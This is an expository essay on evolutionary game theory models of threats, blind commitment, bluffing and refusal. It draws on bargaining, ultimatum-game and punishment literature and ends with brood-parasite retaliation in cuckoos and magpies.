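Raising the stakes makes bargainers tougher. In Heifetz and colleagues' example, paying each side a third for every completed sale raises the stable bias from 0.1 to about 0.17, because being tough now wins more. If threateners respond similarly, those who demand more valuable things should become harder to bargain down, and refusal should make threateners softer by reducing what they can expect to win.

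Unlike a blind committer, however, a moderately tough trader still adjusts to the opponent and gives up only the less profitable deals. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) describes a two-stage demand game in which more rigid bargainers survive and may waste almost the whole pie, but in an ultimatum game selection eliminates them as long as proposers can't directly see responders' commitments.

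### Toughness and fighting

*A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) models disputes over territory in which the two sides may fight if bargaining fails. People's attitudes toward conflict can differ from its material effects on them, and those who do best materially reproduce more. "Irrationally" tough individuals get better bargains but get into more costly conflicts. The attitudes that evolve always lead to some conflict.

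An invented example shows how this can happen. Two groups dispute land worth 10. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 2 in the fighting whoever wins, so a war is worth 3 to each. The first group makes a single offer, which the second either accepts or rejects by going to war. The first group needs to offer only 3, but if the second likes fighting enough to value a war at 5, the first has to offer 5. The second group then gets 2 more without any fighting, provided the first knows about its attitude.

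Selection therefore favors greater toughness as long as the two sides can still agree. But if both groups value a war at more than 5, no division of the land satisfies them both. They fight and get 3 each, though either could have had more by being less tough. Groups close to this limit do very well against softer opponents but fight those that are slightly tougher than usual. Little and Zeitzoff's tough types thus persist and keep causing conflict, because their better bargains make up for what they lose by fighting.

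Fighting can also spread if it hurts rivals more than it hurts the fighter. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) considers small sets of players, such as neighboring countries. Their evolved preferences lead them to fight over accepting some peaceful divisions that ordinary self-interested players would accept. Friedman and Singh mention earlier work in which vengeance survives in small groups because vengeful people harm others' prospects more than their own.

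In the threat model, group size determines whether a blind committer gains an advantage by carrying out a threat. The blind committer loses 0.1 and its target loses 0.6. In a group of five, the other four members lose 0.15 each on average, which is more than the blind committer loses. In a group of 100, the others lose only about 0.006 each, so the blind committer falls behind. The advantage exists only if threateners and targets compete for a place in the next generation, which kidnappers and the families they extort usually don't.

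### What a stubborn bargainer asks for

Many of the stubborn agents who survive in these models want only half the pie, so their survival does not show that extortionists would survive too. In the models, both parties are needed to create the pie, and if they fail to agree, they are no worse off than before they met, whereas a threatener wants something the target already owns.

A fair share can be hard to define once someone has made a threat. In the threat model, compliance leaves the target 0.4 better off than a carried-out threat would, and the threatener 0.3 better off. A target that accepts any agreement giving it at least half of the joint gain would therefore comply. But complying also leaves the target 0.2 worse off than if it had never met the threatener. A target that uses this second comparison would regard giving the threatener anything as unfair.

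Seen this way, refusers most closely resemble Ellingsen's fair agents, and blind committers most closely resemble his greedy obstinate agents. Ellingsen's result for a pie of known size then supports refusal, because greedy demands cannot spread while most agents insist on their fair share. His result for an uncertain pie shows how greedy agents can survive if flexible agents are common, but not that they would survive where everyone refuses.

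But the comparison makes refusal look easier than it is. A fair agent who refuses a demand for 7 out of 10 gives up the remaining 3, less than half of what the greedy agent wanted. In the threat model, a target who refuses a blind committer ends up 0.4 worse off than if it had complied, which is twice the amount demanded. The fair agents in Ellingsen's model could stay in the majority when they lost fairly little from each refusal, but refusers may find that harder if threateners can do a lot of damage.

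Stubborn bargainers also don't always choose to ask for half. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025), players choose which demand to commit to, and committing reduces their payoff. If they bargain only once, they never commit to anything less than the whole pie. If each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, there are equilibria in which patient players commit to half almost every time, as long as the reduction in payoff is small. The model's players choose their demands strategically and are not fixed types whose numbers evolve, but the results suggest that a threatener who bargains with each target only once has little reason to settle for a moderate demand.

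Refusal may also remove blind committers more slowly than greedy bargainers. A greedy bargainer whom everyone refuses earns nothing, while fair agents earn 5 from each other, so the greedy type falls behind quickly. A blind committer competes with abstainers, who also gain nothing from targets, so it falls behind only by what it loses from failed threats.

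## Does it matter whether a commitment can be seen in advance?

A commitment to carry out threats is profitable only if it gets payments from targets who would have refused a less determined threatener, so those targets need some way of knowing that the threatener is committed. In Ellingsen's model, bargainers could recognize each other's type when they met, but a householder who is threatened at the door may know nothing about the person making the threat.

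### Commitment and bluff

A bluffer makes the same demands as a blind committer but does nothing when a target refuses. Suppose for now that targets have no fixed policy and choose whichever option they expect to lose less from. With the threat model's values, these calculating targets comply when they think the threat has more than a one in three chance of being real.

If targets can tell blind committers from bluffers, they pay blind committers 0.2 and give bluffers nothing. Otherwise, they decide based on the mix of threateners, and pay everyone as long as more than a third are blind committers. Bluffers then earn as much as blind committers. If a few targets refuse by mistake, bluffers earn slightly more, because blind committers lose 0.1 on each refusal, so the blind committers' share shrinks. Once it drops below a third, every target refuses and blind committers lose 0.1 on every threat.

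Suppose instead that blind committers are rare, and that targets sometimes recognize them but otherwise take them for bluffers. If targets recognize a blind committer a third of the time, it breaks even. Refusers raise this threshold, since they don't pay even when they know a threat is real. If half of all targets are refusers, the other half must recognize blind committers two thirds of the time. If more than two thirds are refusers, blind committers lose out even if every other target recognizes them.

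### Small biases

A bias such as spite, altruism or overconfidence can act as a commitment, because it gives a person aims that differ from their own material payoff. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game with a continuous range of actions, and for almost every family of such biases, some degree of bias benefits the person who has it, provided that others can observe it. Selection therefore does not produce a population of people who simply maximize their material payoffs.

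To see why, suppose two traders sell in the same market. Each trader's profit per unit is 10 minus the number of units he sells minus half the number his rival sells. If both judge the market correctly, each sells 4 units and earns 16. If one trader overestimates the return on each unit, he sells more, and a rival who knows about his bias sells less. The table shows what the biased trader earns, using the formulas in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007).

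| Overestimate per unit | Rival knows and adjusts | Rival still sells 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 0.1 | 16.02 | 16.00 |
| 0.5 | 16.07 | 15.94 |
| 1 | 16.02 | 15.75 |
| 2 | 15.54 | 15.00 |

Selling slightly too much costs the trader almost nothing, because near the best choice the loss grows with the square of the bias. The benefit from the rival's reaction grows in proportion to the bias, so a small bias gains the trader more than it loses. Heifetz and colleagues showed that a population of such traders moves toward a single moderate bias, about 0.53 in this example. Each trader then earns about 15.5, less than if nobody had been biased.

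Biases can survive even if they are hard to observe. Heifetz and colleagues found this in two versions of the traders' game, one where each player sees the other's bias with some random error and one where players can't see it at all in some encounters. In the example above, a small enough overestimate benefits the player who makes it, however rarely rivals notice it.

This result doesn't carry over to threats so easily. The proof depends on small adjustments, and Heifetz and colleagues point out that it does not fit games with a finite number of actions. A trader can sell slightly less, but a target in the threat model can only comply or refuse. If a threatener is known to carry out one refused threat in ten, a calculating target expects to lose 0.06 by refusing and 0.2 by complying, so it refuses, and the threatener gains nothing from its small commitment. The threatener has to carry out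 more than a third of refused threats before anyone complies, and by then the losses from refusals are no longer small.

### Preferences seen always, sometimes or never

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows any preferences to evolve, rather than one family of biases, and compares populations that differ in how well people can observe each other's preferences. If everyone can observe them, a stable outcome must be efficient, which here means no other shared way of behaving would earn everyone more. If nobody can, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning no one could earn more by changing only their own behavior. In that case, any strict equilibrium, in which anyone who changed alone would earn less, is stable.

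Suppose two people earn 3 each if both choose plan A, 1 each if both choose plan B, and nothing if they choose differently. Everyone currently chooses B. If people can't see each other's preferences, a newcomer who chooses A nearly always meets someone choosing B and earns nothing, so B is stable.

If preferences are visible, a newcomer can choose B with the existing population and A with others like itself. It never earns less than the others and sometimes earns more, so its type spreads. Economists call this argument the secret handshake, and DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton describe it in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. It explains why the efficiency result conflicts with the survival of moderately biased traders. Those traders end up poorer than they need to be, but their model has no newcomers who cooperate only with each other.

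Dekel and colleagues also considered preferences that people can observe only sometimes. As long as everyone sticks to one action instead of choosing at random, the outcome changes little when observability is slightly below perfect or slightly above zero. The exception is that even a tiny amount of observability can undermine an inefficient strict equilibrium. In the example, newcomers who recognize each other once in a hundred meetings can choose A then and B otherwise. B is no longer stable because they lose nothing by doing this.

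The efficiency result rules out a population that keeps carrying out threats, but it doesn't rule out extortion. If everyone is sometimes a threatener and sometimes a target, carrying out threats is inefficient because everyone would have more if they all stopped. But a population in which every target complies wastes nothing, since each threat only transfers 0.2 from the target to the threatener.

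The result for invisible preferences is also inconclusive. In one equilibrium, everyone refuses and nobody threatens, and in another, everyone threatens and every target complies. Neither is strict, because a target that would comply does as well as one that would refuse when nobody threatens, and a bluffer earns as much as a blind committer when every target complies.

### Who moves last

Visibility matters most when one side decides after the other has acted. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, toughness survived in the demand game, but in the ultimatum game, where the responder decides after the proposer makes an offer, it died out if proposers couldn't see it.

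A hypothetical ultimatum game over $10 shows how toughness dies out. Some responders accept any offer, while tough ones reject anything below $5. If proposers can't tell which responders are tough, they earn more by offering everyone $1 as long as fewer than 44% are tough. Tough responders then get nothing and the others get $1. Above 44%, proposers offer everyone $5, so tough responders do no better than the rest. Being tough is therefore never an advantage in this case, and often a disadvantage.

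In a demand game, a high demand can benefit the player who makes it even if nobody knows about it in advance. The agents who asked for 7 out of 10 in the earlier example did as well as the others because enough agents asked for 3. Such bargaining can waste some of the surplus. Poulsen (2004), in *On efficiency, tie-breaking rules and role allocation procedures in evolutionary bargaining*, found that the amount wasted in a simple evolutionary bargaining game depends crucially on how players choose between options that are equally good for them.

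A blind committer is in the same position as the tough responder, because the target decides first and the threatener then has to act on the refusal. The commitment can't influence the target's decision if the target doesn't know about it at the time.

### Recognizing the vengeful

People usually have some idea of who is likely to retaliate, but they make mistakes. Friedman and Singh's model of vengeance includes such mistakes, which explain why selection in the model pushes the vengeful share toward 75%. In their example, partners misjudge 10% of people. When 75% of people are vengeful, a quarter of those who look mild are in fact vengeful. A partner gains 1 by cheating someone instead of cooperating, but loses 4 if the victim takes revenge, so on average the partner gains nothing by cheating someone who looks mild.

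Mild people therefore benefit from other people's errors, and vengeful people become more common as they get easier to recognize. By the same calculation, the balance would be at about 57% vengeful people if partners misjudged 20% of people, and at about 97% if they misjudged only 1%.

Friedman and Singh also let the strength of vengefulness evolve. Stronger vengefulness is easier to see, so partners cheat less often, but each act of revenge does the avenger more harm. In the model's cooperative long-run state, vengefulness settles at the strength where a slight increase would do the avenger as much harm as good. When people become better at perceiving vengefulness, a weaker form is enough, and it weakens so much that people misjudge each other more often than before.

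Imitation can undermine a visible commitment. A mild person who looked vengeful would be trusted like a vengeful one, without the losses that come with taking revenge. Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem, after the butterfly that resembles the monarch. With their numbers, partners gain by cheating even people who look vengeful once fewer than a quarter of those people would retaliate. They mention a possible solution that relies on interactions within and between small groups, but leave the problem open for large populations without such groups.

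### Unseen commitment in small groups

Commitment can also be an advantage when nobody can tell who is committed, if people know how common it is in their group. *Carrot or Stick* (Herold, 2010) models a large population that repeatedly splits into small random groups. In each group, some people choose whether to do others a favor that leaves them worse off, and those others may punish anyone who doesn't. Everyone learns how many punishers are in their group, but not who they are.

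Herold's model fits threats well if complying with a demand is the favor and carrying out a threat is the punishment. Suppose each group has five threateners, all of whom make demands, and five calculating targets. With the usual values, targets comply if at least two of the five threateners are blind committers. Within any group, bluffers do at least as well as blind committers. But sometimes exactly one of the other four threateners in a group is a blind committer, and then the targets comply with all five threateners' demands only if the fifth is a blind committer too.

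In this example, the advantage of tipping the balance outweighs the losses from carrying out threats once blind committers make up more than 11% of all threateners. Above that level they take over completely, and below it they die out. Herold found the same two outcomes for punishers in general. Punishers lose almost nothing when they are common, because people give in and there is nobody to punish. When punishers are rare, few people give in, and punishers lose a lot by punishing the rest.

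In larger groups, one threatener is less likely to change the outcome. With 20 threateners per group, blind committers would need to start above about 32%. In one large population without groups, no individual makes any difference, and Herold found that punishers then die out if people occasionally fail to cooperate by mistake.

People who reward cooperation can help punishers get past their starting threshold. Rewarders can spread from very small numbers because they give something up only when someone has cooperated. Suppose that in the group of five a reward takes 0.1 from the giver's payoff and adds 0.6 to the receiver's. Rewarders then replace some of the bluffers and settle at about a third of the population. Targets now comply if a group contains two threateners who either reward compliance or punish refusal, so even a few blind committers can invade, and they eventually replace everybody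 else. A protection racket might develop in this way, with people who protect those who pay making it easier for people who only threaten to spread.

All of this requires targets to give in when they know their group contains enough blind committers. If every target refuses anyway, no threatener's commitment can make targets give in, and a blind committer loses 0.1 on each threat regardless of group size.

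### Agents that ignore other people's commitments

A refuser does not adjust to the threatener's type. Most models of evolving preferences leave out such agents because they assume that everyone responds optimally to everyone else's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues added agents that take the same action no matter whom they meet, and found that this changed the earlier results.

In the traders' game, if traders respond to each other and only spite or altruism can evolve, the population settles on mild spite, with everyone selling about 4.17 and earning 15.63. But a newcomer who always sells 4.17 earns exactly as much, so selection can't remove it. A population in which everyone always sells 4 can also last. A spiteful trader who joined it would sell 4.2 and earn 15.96 instead of 16, because the others would not cut back. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved for a general class of two-player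 games that when such fixed strategies are possible, spiteful or altruistic preferences are no longer the only ones that can last, and no population can drive out every kind of newcomer.

They then assumed that working out the best response to each opponent lowers an agent's payoff. However small the reduction, only one stable population remains in a single game, and its members all play the ordinary equilibrium action, which for the traders means always selling 4. The same reduction blocks the secret handshake, because an agent that behaves one way with strangers and another with its own kind needs a more complicated rule. While such agents are rare, they almost never meet each other, so the extra complexity lowers their payoff and brings hardly any benefit.

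Fixed actions become less attractive when agents play many different games. An agent with a separate action for each game has to learn all of them, whereas one that gives other players' payoffs a fixed weight can apply the same preference everywhere. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two versions of the traders' game, in which one player's action could hurt or help the other. When the penalty for each separate action was large enough, agents with altruistic or spiteful preferences took over again, provided that players' actions affected each other strongly in at least one of the two games.

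These simulations show that a penalty for complexity can restore the earlier results, but not that it usually does, because the researchers set the penalty to roughly the smallest value that almost always restored them. In one set of runs, it was 100 times the penalty for working out best responses. The researchers acknowledge that this might look unrealistically large, but argue that learning and recognizing the right response for every new situation could take more effort than developing one general way of deciding.

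Refusing every threat is a very simple rule, so a penalty on complexity favors refusers over targets that assess each threatener. The rule stays simple only if targets can easily recognize a threat. Someone who has to learn separately how to deal with muggers, debt collectors and angry neighbors may find it easier to weigh each demand, and visible commitment is effective against people who do that. A penalty on complexity also favors threateners who commit blindly, since threatening everyone is simpler than judging each target.

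### Faking commitment and faking refusal

Targets who will refuse benefit when responsive threateners can see this in advance. That is why a refuser lost less than a complier in the earlier example with 20% blind committers. If responsive threateners can't see who will refuse, they have to go by the share of all targets who refuse. Until that share reaches 67%, they do best to threaten everyone, so a refuser loses 0.6 in every encounter.

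Blind committers act the same whether or not they can see that a target will refuse, which gives targets a reason to fake refusal. A target that looks like a refuser but gives in when threatened is safe from responsive threateners and loses only 0.2 to a blind committer. If 20% of active threateners are blind, this faker loses 0.04 per encounter, a third of the 0.12 that a real refuser loses. Unless faking itself reduces a target's payoff by more than 0.08 per encounter, fakers will spread and replace refusers. Fakers also continue to give in to blind committers. Once fakers make up more than a third of the targets who look like refusers, even responsive threateners gain by threatening this group, and the real refusers in it suffer the harm.

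Threateners can fake commitment in the same way. A bluffer who looks like a blind committer collects from the same targets but avoids the 0.1 loss from carrying out the threat when one refuses. If 10% of targets refuse, bluffing is better than blind commitment as long as faking reduces the bluffer's payoff by less than 0.01 per threat. If half refuse, that limit rises to 0.05, so more refusal makes bluffing more attractive compared with blind commitment.

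Bluffers don't hurt targets who refuse, so targets are better off when bluffers replace blind committers. Fake refusers, however, make real refusal more dangerous. A signal of either kind of commitment is reliable only if it is hard to fake. Anyone can rub his eyes until they are bloodshot, but Schelling's house buyer made a bet that a third party could enforce. Heifetz and colleagues also studied a version of the traders' game in which players can exaggerate their bias, but lose payoff at an increasing rate as they exaggerate more, and real biases survived. A threatener who can easily look fully committed faces no such penalty, so calculating targets would soon have little reason to believe him.

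## Can general refusal last once threats have become rare?

Once widespread refusal has driven out the blind committers, a target who would give in to a threat does as well as one who would refuse, because nobody threatens either of them. Refusal can then become less common without anyone noticing, until threats are profitable again.

This is easiest to see when the only threateners are blind committers and abstainers. In the threat model, a refuser who meets a blind committer loses 0.6 (h), while a complier loses 0.2 (v). Complying therefore weakly dominates refusing, meaning that compliers do better when there are any blind committers and equally well when there are none.

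### How refusal wears away

If x is the share of blind committers among threateners, the replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(v − r(v + c))

dr/dt = −r(1 − r)x(h − v)

The right-hand side of the second equation is never positive, so refusal falls or stays the same. It stays the same if there are no blind committers, or if every target refuses and so there are no compliers to copy.

Suppose 95% of targets refuse and nobody makes threats. Blind committers then arrive from elsewhere and make up 5% of the threatener population. They lose by threatening and gradually disappear, but in the meantime they hurt refusers more than compliers, so refusal falls to 93.7%. The table shows what happens if another 5% arrive each time the previous wave has gone.

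| Wave of blind committers | Refusal share afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before the first | 95.0% |
| First | 93.7% |
| Second | 92.0% |
| Third | 89.6% |
| Fourth | 86.2% |
| Fifth | 80.6% |
| Sixth | 0% |

When the sixth wave arrives, 81% of targets still refuse, which is enough to make threats unprofitable. The newcomers' share drops from 5% to about 1%, but by then refusal has fallen to 67%, or v/(v + c), where threatening breaks even. Below that level blind committers multiply, and blind commitment and compliance reinforce each other, as in the three-type model. By the time refusal has dropped to 10%, about half of all threateners are blind committers. Eventually all threateners are blind committers and all targets comply. With only these two types of threatener, refusal can't recover, because refusers never do better than compliers.

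If refusal starts at 99%, it still collapses in the fourteenth wave. If the threatened harm were 2 instead of 0.6, it would collapse in the second. Refusal lasts longer when targets learn slowly, because blind committers then disappear before many targets have changed their behavior. If targets adjust a tenth as fast as threateners, refusal that starts at 95% survives 57 waves.

Refusal can also become less common when there are no threats. If targets copy one another at random, a population that is 95% refusers has a 15% chance of drifting down to 67% before the compliers disappear.

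### Refusal kept up by error

Drift can also help refusal survive. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studies the ultimatum game, in which accepting a low offer weakly dominates rejecting it. Tough responders can die out in this game if proposers can't see who is tough, but the paper shows that errors can keep enough of them in the population to affect the outcome.

Standard game theory predicts that proposers in the ultimatum game will offer as little as possible and responders will accept. This is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is the best one at every point where that player might have to act, even points the game never reaches. A plan to reject $1 fails this test, because a responder who was offered $1 would do better to take it. But the plan can be part of an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because it costs the responder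 nothing as long as nobody offers $1.

In the main model of Gale and colleagues, a proposer offers a responder between 1 and 40 units out of 40, and each responder has a minimum she will accept. For any amount in that range, it is a Nash equilibrium for all proposers to offer it and all responders to insist on it, but only an offer of 1 is subgame-perfect. When every strategy starts out equally common, the ordinary replicator dynamics lead to an offer of 9, a little over 20% of the total.

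This result alone did not convince the researchers, because low offers almost disappear under the ordinary equation, and responders then have no reason to stop rejecting them. They therefore assumed that some players misread the game and pick up a strategy suited to a different one, so that every offer keeps reappearing. The share xᵢ of proposers who offer i then follows

dxᵢ/dt = (1 − δ)xᵢ(πᵢ − π) + δ(θᵢ − xᵢ)

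where δ is the fraction of proposers who misread the game, πᵢ is the payoff from offering i, π is the proposers' average payoff and θᵢ is the probability that someone who misreads the game offers i. In most of the calculations all 40 offers are equally likely, so θᵢ is 1/40. Responders follow a similar equation with their own error rate. The table shows the offer that nearly all proposers end up making.

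| | Responders err 10% of the time | Responders err 1% of the time | Responders err 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers err 10% of the time | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Proposers err 1% of the time | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Proposers err 0.1% of the time | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Offers settle at 9 when responders err 10% of the time and proposers 1%, but at 2 when the rates are reversed. Proposers' errors keep producing low offers, and responders who reject a low offer lose what they would have gained by accepting it. If low offers are rare, these losses are so small that errors create such responders as fast as selection removes them.

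Only a few responders have to insist on 9. A proposer who offered 8 would keep 32 rather than 31, but would earn less on average if more than about 3% of responders rejected the lower offer. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game*, a working paper on the same model, points out that equilibria with lower offers are easier to stabilize, partly because proposers have more to lose by deviating from them.

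Gale and colleagues expect responders to err more than proposers because people are more careless when less is at stake. A responder who rejects a very low offer gives up very little, while a proposer whose offer is rejected loses nearly everything. When the researchers made error rates depend on the stakes, offers settled at 9 in all 16 cases they report, and responders erred two to three and a half times as often as proposers. Targets who seldom meet a threat would have the same reason to be careless, since their policy on threats hardly affects their payoff.

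In simulations where all responders began with the same minimum, offers settled at that minimum if it was below 10, and usually at 10 if it was higher. Final offers were lower if responders who misread the game tended to accept almost anything.

The researchers compare rejecting low offers to tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again. They think such customs survive because the amounts are small and the occasions rare, so there is too little pressure to remove them. A custom of never paying extortionists might last for the same reason in a town where extortion is rare.

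A custom that seems stable may still be disappearing slowly. In the simulations, offers always moved fairly quickly to 7 or 9 and stayed there for a while, even when they eventually fell to 1. Gale and colleagues also consider what they call the ultralong run, in which random shocks occasionally push a population from one equilibrium to another. They expect the subgame-perfect outcome to prevail over that period, but think the period is too long to matter for laboratory experiments.

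### A game with two offers

To explain their results, Gale and colleagues analyzed a smaller game that fits threats better. The proposer makes either a high offer, which gives each player 2, or a low one. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. This game has the same structure as the chain-store game, which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. In Selten's game, a newcomer decides whether to enter a market dominated by a chain store. If it enters, the chain either tolerates it or starts a price war that hurts both.

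A high offer corresponds to abstaining, a low offer to a threat, acceptance to compliance and rejection to refusal. Compared with making a high offer, the proposer gains 1 from a low offer if the responder accepts it and loses 2 if she rejects it. Compared with receiving a high offer, the responder loses 1 if she accepts a low offer and 2 if she rejects it. In the threat model, v = 1, c = 2 and h = 2, so threats are unprofitable once more than a third of targets refuse.

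If players who misread the game choose either option with equal probability, responders' errors push the refusal share toward 50%, which is above one third. Proposers' errors keep producing low offers, which reduce that share. Gale and colleagues proved that when errors are rare, refusal can last only if responders err more than about 5.8 times as often as proposers. The refusal share then settles between 41% and 50%, and nearly all proposers make high offers. The subgame-perfect outcome is still stable under these conditions, so refusal disappears if too few responders refuse at the start.

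Errors that pull refusal toward 50% can't sustain it if more than half of all targets have to refuse. Gale and colleagues illustrate this by increasing the proposer's payoff for an accepted low offer from 3 to 5, which raises the threshold to 60%. Refusal then always collapses in the long run, however often responders err. The threat model has the same problem, since its threshold is 67%. Such errors can sustain refusal only if a threatener loses more from a refused threat than he gains from a successful one.

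Experiments by Prasnikar and Roth, which Gale and colleagues discuss, fit this pattern. In one of their games, two players benefit if either contributes to a shared project, and the first can leave this to the second. In a simplified version, the second player gets 0.4 by contributing and nothing by refusing, while the first gets 3.7 if the second contributes but only 0.4 by contributing himself. Refusal deters the first player only if about 89% of second players refuse. Play in the experiments was consistent with the subgame-perfect outcome in this game, but not in the ultimatum game.

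Errors could still sustain refusal in the threat model if most targets who misread the situation refused, perhaps because they had learned elsewhere to stand up for themselves. Suppose 90% of these targets refuse and half of the threateners who err make blind threats. When errors are rare, refusal can then last if targets err about eight times as often as threateners. If targets err ten times as often, refusal settles at about 86%.

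Other ways of learning lead to different results. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* describes earlier work on populations playing the ultimatum game, in which everyone uses the same strategy except for a single newcomer who occasionally tries another. Without further restrictions, these populations end up at the subgame-perfect outcome.

Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, studied two players who repeat the two-offer game and tend to change their behavior only when a payoff disappoints them. In the main simulation, the proposer made a high offer in about 62% of rounds and a low offer that the responder accepted in about 37%. Players who were slower to change after a big disappointment did better on average, but when both were slow, the responder rejected more low offers.

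### Where the comparison is loose

Compliance is subgame-perfect only if the blind committer can't reconsider. If he could, he would do better to back down after a refusal, and a target who knew this would refuse. The two-offer game therefore fits only threateners who can't back down.

The full ultimatum game also makes refusal look easier to sustain than it is. A proposer can cut an offer by one unit, and 3% of responders can make that cut unprofitable by rejecting it. A blind committer makes an all-or-nothing demand, and 67% of targets have to refuse before he loses by it. A responder who rejects an offer of 1 out of 40 loses only that 1, but a target who refuses a blind committer can lose much more than the committer demanded. When threats are rare, the average pressure against refusal can be weak, but each refusal that triggers a threat may still be a disaster for the person who refuses.

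Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that Gale and colleagues' results come mainly from the kind of error their model assumes. When most responders accept low offers, a minimum acceptable offer drawn at random from the whole range is usually higher than the existing ones, so errors push minimums up. Akdeniz and van Veelen instead let errors shift a player's strategy only slightly up or down, and found that reaching the same average offers then took much higher error rates.

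A target either refuses a threat or gives in, so the threat model has no small errors of this kind. The objection still matters there, because refusal lasts only if enough of the targets who err happen to refuse.

Akdeniz and van Veelen also tested the idea that errors alone keep refusal going. If rejecting offers never benefited anyone, the most common minimum acceptable offer would be zero, and higher minimums would be progressively rarer. In their pooled data from eight experiments, more people had minimums between 25% and 50% of the total than below 25%. They conclude that a successful explanation must include some benefit from being the kind of person who rejects low offers.

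### Who bears the loss from refusing

When all active threateners are blind committers, refusal has no such private benefit. The refuser suffers the whole harm, while everyone benefits if threats become rarer. Refusing loses 0.4 more than complying, so if each threat it prevents would have taken 0.2 from somebody, targets as a group gain overall when one refusal prevents more than two later threats. But if those threats would have been spread evenly over 1,000 targets, the refuser gains overall only if the refusal prevents more than 2,000 of them. In a village of ten targets, preventing more than 20 would be enough.

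Researchers who study punishment call this the second-order free-rider problem. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* explains that people who cooperate but never punish cheats benefit from other people's punishing without losing anything themselves, so they gradually replace the punishers. Cheats can then return. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* describes the same sequence and lists conditions that can prevent it, such as competition between groups, voluntary participation and interaction within networks.

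Refusers are like the punishers because they make threatening unprofitable at a loss to themselves. Compliers are like the people who cooperate but never punish, except that they do more damage. Someone who fails to punish a cheat only leaves him alone, whereas a complier gives the blind committer 0.2, which helps him persist.

### When threateners choose their targets

Responsive threateners leave refusers alone, so each target has a reason to refuse, regardless of what other targets do. In the full three-type model, this made refusal worthwhile as long as blind committers were less than a third of active threateners.

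This private return can also preserve refusal when threats are rare. Suppose nearly all targets refuse and nearly all threateners abstain, but a few blind committers and a few responsive threateners keep arriving. Refusers do 0.4 worse than compliers each time they meet a blind committer, but 0.2 better each time they meet a responsive threatener. Responsive threateners also last about five times as long, because they lose only 0.02 when they judge a refuser, while blind committers lose 0.1 on each refusal. Over its stay, a responsive newcomer therefore helps refusal two and a half times as much as a blind one harms it.

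If more than two responsive threateners arrive for every five blind committers, nearly all targets go on refusing. If only one responsive threatener arrives for every five blind committers, the share of targets who refuse settles at about 94%, provided that newcomers of both kinds are rare. The targets who still comply allow a few responsive threateners to survive, whose threats stop compliance from spreading.

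All of this requires responsive threateners to know something about the people they might threaten. *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* (Sigmund, Nowak and Page, 2000) models a similar effect of information. As Akdeniz and van Veelen describe it, proposers sometimes learn what a responder has accepted before, and offer less to those who have accepted little. Akdeniz and van Veelen built a version in which proposers see a responder's minimum with a fixed probability. As they raised this probability from zero, responders became more demanding on average. Proposers then also made higher offers to people whose minimum they couldn't see, because any of them might be demanding. So refusers can protect other targets even while acting in their own interest.

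Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, calculated how often such information has to be available. In their model, one player decides whether to help another, who can then punish the first. Some players are opportunists, who resemble responsive threateners. When they know the other player's reputation, they help only if that player punishes people for not helping. Others never help, whatever they know, and these resemble blind committers.

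In a large population, punishing people who don't help is worthwhile if players know each other's reputation with a probability above p/(p + b), where p is what the punisher loses by punishing and b is what the help is worth. If the punisher loses 1 and help is worth 4, the threshold is 20%. Above the threshold, punishment spread even if nobody used it at first. When players knew nothing about each other, it died out.

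Even a population above the threshold can stop punishing. If everybody helps, punishers have no one to punish, so players who never punish can replace them by drift. Players who never help can then return. Hilbe and Traulsen describe this path as unlikely, but refusal is open to the same kind of drift. If all threateners abstain without judging their targets, compliers can accumulate, and the next blind committers to arrive may find enough of them to make a profit. If responsive threateners arrived first, they would take from those compliers and leave the refusers alone, which would make refusal more common before the blind committers came.

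## What happens when targets meet the same threatener again?

A blind committer gains nothing by hurting a target it will never see again. But if the two keep meeting, the harm may persuade the target to comply next time, so carrying out a threat can benefit the committer. Biologists have looked for this pattern in birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and game theorists have studied it in repeated games of cooperation.

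### Do cuckoos and cowbirds punish refusal?

Cuckoos and cowbirds are brood parasites, which lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, called hosts, that then raise the chicks. Some hosts throw the foreign eggs out, but many accept eggs that look nothing like their own. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that some parasites force hosts to accept the eggs by checking on them and destroying the nests of hosts that have removed them. If so, the parasite is a threatener and the host is its target, which complies by raising the foreign chick or refuses by throwing out the egg. The parasite doesn't announce its demand, so a host can find out about the threat only by refusing.

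Critics replied that destroying a nest takes effort and does nothing for an egg the host has already thrown out. Retaliation also can't work unless hosts that accept the egg still raise some of their own young. A newly hatched common cuckoo pushes every other egg and chick out of the nest, so its hosts lose the whole brood even if they accept the egg. Acceptance alone is not evidence of retaliation, because hosts may accept cuckoo eggs for other reasons. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, calculated that reed warblers should accept well-disguised eggs unless cuckoos lay in more than about 19% of nests, because warblers that try to remove such an egg often pick the wrong one or break their own.

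Great spotted cuckoo chicks don't push the host's chicks out, so the magpies that raise them in southern Spain may still have chicks of their own to protect. In an experiment published in 1995, Manuel Soler and colleagues removed cuckoo eggs from magpie nests. Predators then attacked most of those nests and a smaller share of the comparison nests. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*, Soler's team had never seen cuckoos prey on nests before, and other scientists who looked for this behavior in great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan didn't find it.

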